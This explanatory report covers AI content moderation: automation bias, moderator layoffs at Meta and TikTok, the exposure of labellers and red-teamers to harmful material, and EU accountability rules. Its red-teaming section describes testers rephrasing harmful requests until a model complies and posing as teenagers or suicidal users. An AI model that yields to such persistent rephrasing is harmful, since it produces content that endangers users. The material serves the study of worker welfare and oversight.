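Moderation software can show reviewers the model's verdict along with the post. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions and discount contrary evidence, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the screen and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

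Suggestions also influence people in experiments on labelling and moderation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task moved towards a language model's suggestions. The paper cautions that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence and that experts might resist more. Content moderators have more training than most crowdworkers but only seconds for each decision.

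AI suggestions can make a reviewer fairer in some respects and less fair in others. *Power Echoes* (2026) randomly assigned 50 people to moderate disputes between a stronger and a weaker party, with or without AI suggestions. People working without suggestions showed five biases in favour of the stronger party. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but amplified one and introduced another.

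Whether suggestions reduce mistakes depends on how often they are right. In an invented example, moderators get 1,000 uncertain posts, and the model's suggestion is wrong for 300 of them. Without suggestions, the moderators would misjudge 100 posts. With suggestions, they accept 40 per cent of the wrong ones (120 mistakes) and reject 2 per cent of the right ones (14 mistakes), for a total of 134. If only 50 suggestions were wrong, the total at the same rates would be 39. Suggestions therefore help most with posts that the model could have handled alone, and may increase mistakes on the uncertain ones that it passes to people.

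A platform that relies on human review as a safeguard can hide the model's label until the reviewer has made a first decision. This matters most for appeals and random samples. If reviewers checking a sample can see the model's labels and tend to agree with them, the model will appear more accurate than it is. The platform can also insert posts with labels it knows are wrong and record how many reviewers notice.

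Pay and performance rules can undermine these precautions. A moderator who has 21 seconds for a video and loses points for disagreeing with the official label has good reason to accept whatever the software suggests. Some moderators may accept it without watching the video, which reduces their exposure but means the human check adds nothing to the model's decision.

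## What has happened to moderators' jobs

Since the start of 2025, Meta, TikTok and their contractors have cut thousands of jobs in moderation and related work. Language models replaced some of those people. In other cases the companies moved the work to another country or ended a contract for reasons they have barely explained. The reason for a cut matters when judging whether automation reduces harm, because if a company moves the work from Dublin to a cheaper office, a person still has to watch the graphic videos.

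### Review requests and staff at Meta

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside vendors "over the next few years" and strengthen its own systems and workforce. Those vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

The *Financial Times* reported in June that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and could replace more than 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year. Contractors would lose their jobs first, because Meta could let their contracts lapse (heise online, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026). Meta denied that saving money was the main purpose.

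Accounts of the report disagree about which year the 50 per cent covers. The Decoder says 2025, while 凤凰网科技, writing on 25 June 2026, says "this year". The correct year is almost certainly 2026, because Meta was still testing its more advanced systems in late 2025 and began to deploy them in 2026, so they could hardly have taken over half of all requests before then. It is less clear whether the figure is an average since January or the level Meta had reached by June.

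Some coverage also confused review requests with the people who handle them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applied the 90 per cent figure to staff instead of review requests, and to all content instead of certain types. eMarketer's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* uses "processes" in the headline but "employees" in the text.

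The share of items a model takes over can differ greatly from the share of work it removes. Suppose a team receives 90 simple items that take 10 seconds each and 10 difficult ones that take a minute each, for a total of 1,500 seconds. If a model takes over 50 of the simple items, the team loses half its items but only a third of its work. If the model takes over all 90, the team loses 90 per cent of its items and 60 per cent of its work. The accounts of the *Financial Times* report mention layoffs at contractors but give no number.

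In November, employees told the *Guardian* that Meta was moderating with "skeleton teams". Two accounts of that article differ on how much the teams shrank. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, layoffs cut some teams by half or two-thirds. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff, which would mean cuts of a half or a third. Both accounts include teams that lost half their staff, but neither gives a total. One employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem found that Meta had disbanded them.

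Meta was shrinking for other reasons too. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large restructurings, reports that in May 2026 Meta announced about 8,000 job cuts worldwide, including 350 of its roughly 1,800 staff in Ireland, while moving 7,000 people into AI-related roles. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes a Reuters investigation into a plan to hand much of the staff's daily work to AI agents. Meta dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the agents did not work as well as expected. The plan covered the whole company, so a moderation team may have lost people because of it rather than because a model had learned to judge posts.

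### TikTok's cuts

At TikTok, most of the job losses have been in trust and safety, the division that includes moderation. The table shows how many jobs TikTok planned to cut or put at risk in Europe, which may differ from the number of people who left.

| Announced | Place | Jobs | Work affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dublin | About 300 | Trust and safety |
| July 2025 | Berlin | 165 | 150 in trust and safety, 15 in TikTok Live |
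| Mid-2025 | Netherlands | 300 | Moderation |
| August 2025 | London | 300 | Moderation |
| July 2026 | Dublin | 667 at risk, about 300 after new roles | Mostly trust and safety |

The London and Dutch figures come from the Mediapart journalist Dan Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*.

Eurofound reports that TikTok planned to replace its 150-person Berlin team with AI or outside contractors, citing efficiency. The trade union Verdi accused management of blocking talks on notice periods and severance pay, and workers went on strike in July 2025. The strikes do not seem to have saved the jobs, since Dan Israel lists the Berlin team among those TikTok dismissed that summer. Former moderators in London were still contesting their dismissal in November 2026, according to Elton.

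TikTok has repeatedly cut jobs at its Dublin office. The 2025 round covered about a tenth of its Irish workforce (Eurofound, 2025). In July 2026 the company put 667 jobs at risk and offered 321 new ones that affected staff could apply for. The net loss would be 346, though The Irish Times (2026) and Eurofound both put it at about 300. Dan Israel describes the 667 as 40 per cent of TikTok's Irish staff, which implies a workforce of roughly 1,700, down from about 3,000 at its peak. In September, weeks after the last round, TikTok told Dublin staff about further layoffs (*Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs*, The Irish Times, 2026).

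Net Influencer reports that TikTok described the July restructuring as a move away from "legacy frontline tasks" towards specialised jobs that need more judgement. Dan Israel quotes an open letter from the Irish tech workers' union, which says the threatened staff included the people who write TikTok's rules, experts in particular languages and markets, and specialists in child abuse, extremism and self-harm. Those jobs already require a great deal of judgement, so the letter is hard to reconcile with TikTok's description unless the new roles replaced most of them.

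The Communications Workers' Union represents some of the Dublin staff. When the 2025 cuts became official, it said their extent had shocked employees (CWU's *TikTok Announce Redundancies* (2025)). In 2026 the union asked TikTok to cut far fewer jobs and called for stronger regulatory oversight of the platform, according to the Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*. But by mid-August TikTok was offering termination agreements and expected those who signed to leave at the end of the month.

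The way TikTok chose whom to keep was also in dispute. Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment complaints, heard that staff in an earlier round of cuts had not known a content moderation quiz would count towards the decision, according to a headline in The Irish Times' *TikTok cuts 'handful' of Irish roles* (2025). In 2026, one employee told The Irish Times that TikTok had tested some people on policies they did not use in their daily work.

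Changes to moderators' jobs are less well documented outside Europe. TikTok laid off staff in Singapore and Indonesia on 1 July 2026. It said it was centralising its workforce in Singapore but did not say how many jobs it had cut. It described the Indonesian layoffs as a realignment of research and development, which may have had nothing to do with moderation.

### Contractors in Spain, Ireland and Kenya

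The contractor Telus International made the largest documented cut, laying off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 when Meta ended its contract. That was more than TikTok's European cuts combined. Telus had moderated for Meta there since 2018 through a local company, CCC Barcelona Digital Services, covering Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese.

The main unions agreed a redundancy package, but a smaller union, FIST, went to court to have the dismissals cancelled and the staff rehired, alleging that the dismissals were retaliation. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), FIST told the court that more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay that varied with their working language, and that some had complained of psychological harm from violent content. FIST also rejects the economic justification,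 because Telus still offers services elsewhere in Europe.

Lawyers for Meta and Telus replied that the reasons were economic. Meta's lawyer called the company's relationship with CCC "purely commercial" and denied that the companies formed a single network. If the court accepts this, Meta could end the work of more than 2,000 people without dismissing any of them. The court heard the case on 15 September 2026 and gave no date for its ruling.

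RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter, reports two further cases. In Dublin, 720 people at a contractor for content moderation and AI training were at risk of losing their jobs. In Kenya, more than 1,000 data annotators lost their jobs in February 2026 when Meta abruptly ended a large contract. Annotators label data for AI systems, so the Kenyan losses are not evidence that models have replaced moderators.

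### How much of this is due to AI

Meta's cuts to contracted review in 2026 are the clearest case, since models took over work that Meta used to send to people. Even there, the effect of AI is hard to separate from cost-cutting. TechSpot reports that Meta plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026, and insiders told the *Financial Times* that savings on moderation would help pay for AI. Meta says the reason is quality, citing tests in which its models did better than people. Both reasons could apply, since a model could cost less and also make fewer mistakes.

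This explanation fits the Barcelona layoffs poorly. Meta ended the contract in 2025, while it was still testing its advanced systems. It had also cut back proactive enforcement against less serious violations, which would leave moderators with less to review. Looser rules may therefore have eliminated more jobs in Barcelona than language models did, but price is an equally plausible cause, and the court has not yet decided whether retaliation played a part.

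In internal correspondence, TikTok proposed sending the Dublin work to its offices in other countries, outside vendors and automated systems, with the rest going to the new Dublin roles. One affected employee had noticed a marked increase in the use of AI but did not believe it was the "primary driving factor". He said that the workload in Dublin had fallen and that the company did not expect it to recover. The fall doesn't show whether AI was the cause, because moving work to another office would also reduce the workload. Mediapart is more sceptical and calls AI a pretext.

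These causes affect the harm to moderators differently. If a model judges a video by itself, no moderator has to watch it. If TikTok sends the video to a vendor in a cheaper country, someone else watches it, probably for less money. Looser rules spare the moderator, but users can still see the video. To show that the Dublin cuts reduced traumatic viewing, TikTok would have to publish the hours of human review before and after the cuts, including hours worked by its vendors.

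### After dismissal

TikTok offered the Dublin staff one month's pay for each year of service, plus one month. The office opened in June 2020, so even someone who had worked there since then would get about seven months' pay. Workers told The Irish Times that jobs in the city's tech sector had become harder to find, and one said the redundancies had visibly affected colleagues' mental health.

To get the money, employees had to agree not to pursue any complaint or claim against the company. This could be a bigger concession for a moderator than for most office workers, because trauma symptoms can appear or worsen after the job has ended. The Irish courts would have to decide whether such a waiver blocks a claim for an injury that was undiagnosed at signing, but the waiver could discourage people from making one.

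Another clause barred them from making requests or complaints under data protection law about how TikTok had processed their personal data. Such requests let people obtain the records a company holds about them. A moderator's records could include performance scores and perhaps logs of the videos they reviewed, which would help show what the job had exposed them to.

Dismissal can also end access to counselling, since an employer's wellbeing service is normally for current staff. The severance terms The Irish Times describes include no continued treatment. Former moderators can see an ordinary therapist, but non-disclosure agreements may make them afraid to explain what they saw, as happened to some of Sama's former workers in Nairobi.

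Extending care would be cheap compared with the billions insiders expect Meta to save. A year of weekly sessions at €80 each would cost about €4,200 per person, or €8.6 million for everyone who lost a job in Barcelona.

Migrant moderators have more to lose when their jobs end, because those whose residence permits depend on the job may have to leave the country. Companies that review many languages from one city often recruit abroad. The former Sama moderators who said they had no proper work permits were in an even weaker position.

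### The moderators who remain

Moderators who keep their jobs generally get a harder queue, which makes old speed targets unrealistic. In the example of the team with 100 items, the average item took 15 seconds without the model. The average rises to 20 seconds when the model takes over 50 simple items, and to a minute when it takes over all 90 simple items. If the manager keeps the target at 15 seconds, moderators have to rush the most difficult decisions or fall behind. They also lose the harmless clips that had given them a few seconds' rest between disturbing ones.

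Some of the remaining work is checking the software and correcting bad suggestions like those that moderators described to Bloomberg. Smaller teams make it harder to get help with those decisions. A Meta employee told the *Guardian* that even people who know someone at the company struggle to reach anyone who can resolve a highly nuanced case, and that it was "so much more difficult now" (Harrison Dupré).

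Job insecurity adds to the strain. "There is always this sense of instability," one TikTok worker in Dublin told The Irish Times, describing a baseline level of stress among some staff. This stress does not come from graphic videos, so a model that removed all of them would not relieve it, and could make it worse if it led the company to make another round of cuts.

The new jobs could still be better than the old ones. Both companies say they want people to focus on decisions that need expertise, and such work could bring higher pay, more time for each case and direct employment. RMIT suggests moving more of the jobs in-house so that companies take responsibility for supporting their workers. Meta also promised to strengthen its internal workforce, but two months later it cut a tenth of its own staff.

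### Whether losing a harmful job is a gain

There is a good case for welcoming the end of some of this work, because it is hard to justify paying someone to watch a beheading video if a model can reliably recognise it. The Oversight Board, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, counts sparing reviewers "some of the most odious and harmful content" among the possible benefits of Meta's plan, though it also warns of risks. RMIT agrees that it would be good if fewer workers were traumatised.

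Much of this benefit would go to people who never take the job. If moderators stay for only a few years, having a model take over a queue of graphic content today would spare several successive groups of recruits from seeing it over the next decade. These people won't know what they avoided, and no union represents them.

Job losses harm the current workers, who have already seen the material. Losing the job does not remove their symptoms, as the medical reports from Kenya showed. Dismissal may help some people recover by ending their exposure, but it also takes away their income and perhaps their treatment.

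Many moderators and their unions are asking for safer work and more say over it. The union in Dublin wants recognition, collective bargaining and properly staffed safety teams. In Barcelona, FIST wants all 2,062 people to get their jobs back, including those who had complained of psychological harm. People can object to what a job does to them and still need the wage. Some moderators are also proud of the work. Lynda Ouazar, the former TikTok moderator, calls moderators the platform's "front line" and says they protect the public from what the software misses (Elton).

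Unions do not speak for every moderator, however. One of the Dublin employees said many colleagues had taken the severance package because the workplace was so stressful and unstable. Some may have been glad to go, and others may have expected to lose their jobs anyway.

Companies also have options besides keeping a harmful job or abolishing it. In the 100-item example, the model that took over 50 simple items saved a third of the team's time. The company could dismiss a third of the team, or it could keep everyone and either allow 30 seconds for each remaining item instead of 20 or use the time for breaks and for rotating people away from graphic queues. Companies that expect AI to cut their costs are unlikely to keep everyone without pressure from a union or a regulator, presumably because it would save no wages.

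The main studies of moderators' health cannot show which of these outcomes has been more common, because neither Spence and DeMarco nor Savio and colleagues compared the same workers before and after a company automated their reviews. Meta gave no figures on moderators' health when it announced its new systems.

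## The disturbing work behind the models

Some of the moderators who lost their jobs had probably helped train the models that replaced them. According to heise online, Meta's moderating models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, and ByteDance fine-tuned its model on a million videos that people had judged. Developers also rely on people to view harmful material at other stages. Data labellers tag examples for training, experts label separate examples for testing, and red-teamers try to make a general-purpose model produce harmful output so developers can fix its weaknesses.

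Training a model on moderators' past decisions causes no extra exposure, because they had to view the posts anyway. Companies can also reuse those decisions when they change models. heise online reports that Meta first moderated with Google's Gemini and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. After a switch like that, nobody has to view the old posts again to train or test the new model. But old decisions cover only the rules and kinds of abuse that existed when people made them, so somebody has to label new examples for anything else. A company that has handed most decisions to a model also collects fewer new human decisions.

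### One label, from Kenya to ChatGPT

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes the best-documented case. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, the contractor that also moderated Facebook in Nairobi, because it wanted a detector for toxic text. About three dozen workers labelled the passages in three teams, which covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

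In early March 2022, one of the labelers was reading an explicit story that began with a rape and later left the victim's consent ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, but the document that records her question contains no reply.

A more senior worker could check a passage's label before Sama delivered the batch to OpenAI for training. In the standard method, the detector estimates the probability that the passage is sexual violence, say 30 per cent. If the label is "yes", the training software calculates an error of −ln(0.3), or about 1.2, and adjusts the detector's parameters slightly to raise the estimate. If the label is "no", the error is −ln(0.7), or about 0.36, and the adjustment lowers the estimate. After many thousands of such adjustments, the detector can score unlabelled text. OpenAI built it into ChatGPT to check replies before users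 saw them, and also used the labelling work to help remove toxic text from training data.

The workers told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some well over 1,000 words long. Sama put the number at 70. Take-home pay was about $1.32 to $2 an hour by Perrigo's account and $1.46 to $3.74 by Sama's, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them, and one had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They had read only text, so removing the pictures does not make this work safe. They also said counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time, and OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty.

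Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, after a pilot in which it collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI. A billing document classed some of them as CSAM. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost the monthly bonus of about $70 that they had received for explicit content on top of their basic pay of $170. Others lost their jobs.

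### Data labellers in 2025 and 2026

Kenyan labellers were still describing similar work years later. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, says labellers spent whole days on pictures of crime scenes and zoomed in on the wounds of dead people to outline them. Outlining every wound takes closer attention and much more time than the 20 seconds a moderator might spend on such a picture.

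Michael Geoffrey Asia, the association's secretary general, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job, exchanging sexual messages with strangers as the person behind an AI companion. He developed insomnia and PTSD and lost interest in sex with his wife, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). Because he did both jobs over the same period, his symptoms cannot be attributed to the annotation alone. The association wants better pay, better mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Kenya has no law that specifically regulates data annotation.

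Much of this work serves purposes other than moderation. For example, developers can use the crime-scene pictures to train a model to write autopsy reports. BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (2026) says that generative AI has increased demand for data work since 2022 and has often intensified workers' exposure to violent content, but gives no measurements. Counting all that exposure against automated moderation would be unfair, since developers would need many of the same labels to build a chatbot.

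Conditions in the United States can be poor too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, describes a survey of 160 data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Only 23 per cent had health insurance through their employer, and 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The survey covered data workers in general, including people who rate search results, so it does not show how many handle traumatic material.

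Several American workers have sued. A class action filed in January 2025 accuses the data company Scale AI and two related firms of failing to disclose how disturbing the work was (Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability* lists depression, anxiety and PTSD among the alleged injuries. Scale declined to discuss the lawsuits with the news agency AFP, but said that it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers a support hotline. Workers paid by the task may lose income if they stop. A separate case, about pay and employment status rather than psychological harm, led to a $12.5 million settlement fund with preliminary court approval, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

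The companies at the top of the chain dispute some of the workers' accounts. After Equidem reported PTSD and substance dependency among labellers and moderators, OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Meta said it requires contractors to provide 24-hour on-site support (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

Simple labelling jobs are also disappearing. RMIT describes a shift towards specialists and says advertisements for annotators with doctorates are now fairly common. Specialists may earn more and be freer to refuse a task, but their qualifications don't protect them from the effects of watching graphic videos.

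### Red-teaming

Unlike labellers and moderators, who judge material that already exists, a red-teamer has to think of a harmful request, write it persuasively and keep rephrasing it until the model complies or the attempt fails. RMIT reports that one man who tested safety guardrails for Meta said he had spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile". In another Meta project, hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers to test how rival chatbots handled suicide, drugs and sex (Constantin, 2026, *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots*).

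*When Testing AI Tests Us* calls red-teaming "interactional labor" and argues that it carries risks that reviewing does not. A tester may have to adopt the language of a white supremacist, then read and document the racist text that results. This can cause moral injury, the guilt or shame a person feels after committing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs. In interviews the paper cites, the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. Studies have found moral injury in moderators too, but moderators witness harmful material that others made, while red-teamers help produce it.

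Direct evidence comes mainly from those interviews and press accounts, in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD. These accounts show that some red-teamers suffer, but not how many. In an early study by the AI company Anthropic, red-teamers mostly felt positive about their tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of this work.

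The paper on red-teamers' mental health therefore relies heavily on comparisons. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. The parallel is distant because red-teamers know they are typing to a machine and harm nobody. A closer one is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and the reaction was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text. But stress during an experiment is much less serious than an illness that lasts for months.

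Many of the proposed protections come from acting. After a session, red-teamers would "de-role", for instance by thinking of the malicious user as a separate person, and then discuss with colleagues how playing the part had felt. Remote workers could use a different username or chat application for testing. The paper also recommends:

- a mixture of assignments, so that nobody works only on the worst subjects;
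- confidential support that is clearly separate from the employer;
- paid peer supporters, including former moderators;
- regular reports on which safety features resulted from the testing;
- a professional body that could negotiate debriefing time and health cover.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* also suggests content warnings, breaks, and the right to opt out or choose topics. These precautions are reasonable, but their effect on red-teamers' health is unproven. *When Testing AI Tests Us* proposes controlled trials and warns that automated red-teaming may leave people with the unusual and disturbing cases that the software handles badly, much as automated moderation can concentrate graphic videos in a smaller queue.

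### Whether total exposure falls

One label can inform millions of later decisions, so a large platform should be able to prevent far more views of harmful content than labelling requires. Suppose a model needs 50,000 harmful examples, each labelled by three people, and then spares moderators 10,000 harmful views a day. The labelling takes 150,000 views, which the model offsets in 15 days. If changes in rules and in users' behaviour require the platform to replace a fifth of the labels every three months, each round adds 30,000 views, which the model offsets in three days.

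On a small platform, where the same model would save only 100 views a day, it would never save as many views as its labelling required. Offsetting the original labelling alone would take about four years, and replacing labels would require 30,000 views a quarter while the model saved about 9,000. Such a platform would do better with a model that follows a written policy and needs labels only for testing. A reasonably precise test of recall needs about 340 violations, and if three people viewed each one, the model would offset those views in about ten days.

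Counting views can also mislead. If each training label took ten minutes of careful annotation and each moderation decision took 20 seconds, the large platform would need 450 days rather than 15 to save as much viewing time as the labelling took. Most moderation labels need much less than ten minutes, but the difference matters for work like Kanyugi's. A company could also reduce total viewing while sending most of what remains to labellers with lower pay and less support than the moderators they replaced.

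Total exposure probably declines at the largest platforms if models act without a human confirming each decision. To confirm this, a company would have to publish how many harmful items people viewed, how long they viewed them and how severe the material was, for each quarter before and after automation. The figures would have to cover moderators, auditors, labellers and red-teamers, including contractors' staff, and show how many people had daily exposure. No large platform or AI developer appears to publish such a count. NCMEC comes closest with its yearly count of files labelled by staff, but that covers one hotline and only some of these measures. Joan Kinyua, the founding president of the Data Labelers Association, argues in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that the usual talk of "human capital" makes data workers invisible, and the companies' moderation statistics do leave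 them out.

### Synthetic examples and labels from models

Developers can reduce the need for human labels by having a language model write the examples, label them, or both. In 2023, for example, OpenAI proposed training a smaller model on GPT-4's labels.

However, synthetic text tends to be too easy to classify. The moderation models that Machlovi and colleagues tested did much better on sentences written by a GPT model than on text collected in earlier research. Some of that gap came from bad human labels, but the rest suggests that a classifier trained only on synthetic hate speech would learn the explicit kind and miss much of the irony and slang. A model also can't write realistic examples of a new slur until someone has noticed it.

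Labels from models also contain errors. In Becker and colleagues' tests, nearly one in five of the texts that GPT-5-mini labelled hateful were harmless. A classifier trained on those labels would tend to learn the same mistakes, including the model's weaker performance on hate speech about Black and Asian people. People could check a sample or only the uncertain labels, but that would again expose them to the material. ByteDance still needed annotators to correct a model's descriptions of violating videos.

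Synthetic data has further limits for images. A realistic picture of a mutilated body may disturb the person who checks it even if the body isn't real. Generating CSAM to train a detector would usually be a crime, so developers of those detectors have to rely on the few organisations legally allowed to handle real files.

### Whether the burden could pass to the model

Anthropic has examined whether harmful requests might be bad for its own models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported that the model avoided harmful tasks when it had a choice, showed apparent distress in its replies when users persistently sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations. That August, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end extreme conversations in its consumer chat apps, but stressed that it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status.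 These reports do not establish that Claude feels anything, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and that training could produce the same behaviour without any experience behind it. The tests also mainly involved people asking for harmful help rather than models labelling strangers' posts, and they provide little evidence about small classifiers that output a single number. If moderating models could suffer, the scale would matter enormously, because one model may judge more posts in a day than a human moderator does in a lifetime. For now, the evidence that this work harms people is much stronger than the evidence that it harms models.

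## Who answers for automated decisions

In a hypothetical case, a platform's model makes two mistakes. It removes a local newspaper's photograph of a bombed market, although the rules allow the photograph behind a warning screen. It also leaves up a comment under another of the newspaper's posts that tells the reporter who took the picture, "I know which stall your mother runs." The comment is a threat, but the model gives it a low score because it contains no violent words. The platform rents the model from an AI company and pays a contractor for the moderators who check uncertain cases.

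### The platform, the supplier and the contractor

The newspaper notices at once that its photograph is missing. The platform's records show only a removal made with high confidence, so the platform learns of the mistake if the newspaper appeals or if the post turns up in a random sample. The missed threat is harder to discover because nobody at the platform looks at it unless someone reports it. If a model also sorts the reports, it may dismiss this one for the same reason it missed the comment.

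The platform can correct most errors itself. It can restore a wrongly removed photograph, delete a threat the model missed, edit its rules and rerun the model on similar posts. The contractor's moderators can decide appeals the platform sends them, but they can't change the rules. Only the supplier can retrain a closed model, but it normally learns of a mistake only if the platform reports it.

Wisniak examines language-model moderation under human rights law in a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), and describes a loss of accountability when platforms rent a model instead of building their own classifier. A platform that built its own could fix the model or its training data, but with a rented model it may be unclear whose job that is. Wisniak applies the UN's principles for business, under which a company's duty depends on whether it caused a harm, contributed to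 it or is merely linked to it, and concludes that nobody has yet worked out properly which of these applies to developers and which to platforms.

The law puts most of the responsibility on the platform, with large exceptions. EU law shields a platform from liability for a user's illegal post until the platform knows of it, and then requires quick action. The reporter's complaint might not count as knowledge, because it could take a lawyer to decide whether a remark about a market stall is a crime. A platform must also alert the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life.

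It is unsettled whether a platform legally "knows" about content that only its model has processed. If it does, a company that screens every post takes on far more responsibility. Otherwise, replacing reviewers with software could reduce what the company is legally considered to know.

The supplier answers mainly to the platform, under their contract. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will cover software and medically recognised psychological harm, so someone injured after a missed threat might try to sue a model's developer. Such a claim is untested, and the loss of a post doesn't count as damage under the rules. The contractor has duties to its moderators as their employer, but usually none to the newspaper or the reporter.

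### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates how platforms make and review these decisions. A platform that removes the photograph by mistake has generally complied if it explains the removal and restores the photograph after a complaint. The smallest companies are exempt from many of the duties, and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra ones.

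| Duty | What the platform has to provide | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a removal | The rule, the facts and any use of automation | Which model it used and how confident the model was |
| Internal complaints | A free review that is not solely automated | Whether the reviewer saw the model's verdict first |
| Outside dispute settlement | Cooperation in good faith | A promise to follow the outcome |
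| Transparency report | Accuracy and possible error rates of automated tools, complaints and reversals | Separate figures for language models |
| Staffing report (largest platforms only) | Moderation staff for each official EU language, with their training and support | Exposure to graphic material, illness and resignations |

The platform must also describe its use of algorithms and human review in its terms and conditions, according to a European Parliament summary.

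The most important rule for automated decisions is the complaints rule in Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. It gives users at least six months to complain about a removal, a restriction on visibility, an account suspension or a loss of earnings from their posts. People who report content can also complain if the platform refuses to act. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

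This rule applies only to complaints, so a platform can still make first decisions with no human involved. It also doesn't specify how much the human reviewer has to do. A reviewer who sees the model's verdict with the complaint and approves it in ten seconds arguably satisfies the wording, and people tend to follow a model's suggestions.

If the complaint fails, the newspaper can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This costs users little or nothing, but the result does not bind the platform. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, has found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, including posts they should have removed and posts they should have kept. These cases can't be turned into an error rate, because they are only the disputes that users cared enough to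 pursue. They are also few compared with the total, since Meta alone, by its own 2025 figures, made that many mistakes worldwide about every five minutes.

### What the published figures leave out

The DSA's phrase "automated means" covers a hash match, an old spam classifier and a language model alike. When platforms send their reasons for removals to the European Commission's public database, they mark whether a decision was fully, partly or not automated, but not what kind of tool they used, so a company could replace all its classifiers with language models without the change showing in the data.

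Meta's voluntary reports have the same gap. In its March 2026 summary, Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled false positives in the last quarter of 2025. It did not name the tool or say how many posts were affected, so people whose posts disappeared then could not connect their case with the bug. Meta also did not separate language models from other systems or report how often people overturned the systems' decisions.

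Even a published reversal rate could mislead. Suppose a model removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them by mistake. Appeals come from 10 per cent of the people whose posts were wrongly removed (1,000) and 1 per cent of the others (900). Reviewers restore 900 posts, all wrongly removed. The company could truthfully report that reviewers overturned 47 per cent of the decisions they reviewed, or 0.9 per cent of all removals, although 10 per cent of the removals were mistakes. For such figures to be useful, a company would have to publish them alongside results from random samples, and separate the decisions first made by people from those first made by models.

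The largest platforms must also report accuracy separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages. This addresses one of the main complaints about automated moderation, but it leaves out Arabic, Turkish and Amharic. York and McSherry, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, cite leaked Meta documents showing that the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. This shows how bad the results can be in a language for which no regulator requires figures, though the software predates current language models.

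Platforms can also change their thresholds without telling anyone. At a June 2025 panel, Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights group Access Now said that Meta had lowered the confidence it required before acting on Arabic content from 85 to 25 per cent during a crisis. Her remarks appear in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025). If the scores were well calibrated, about three in four posts scoring just above the new threshold would have broken no rule. An annual average could easily hide a few weeks at the lower threshold.

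### Appealing against an account ban

Losing an account can do much more damage than losing a post. In September 2026, Meta shut down the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman whose Facebook profile was 20 years old. Meta told her that her account "doesn't follow our rules" without saying which rule. She appealed and learned within minutes that her case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which retells reports by The Canadian Press and CBC. Only chatbots answered her, and they couldn't resolve the problem.

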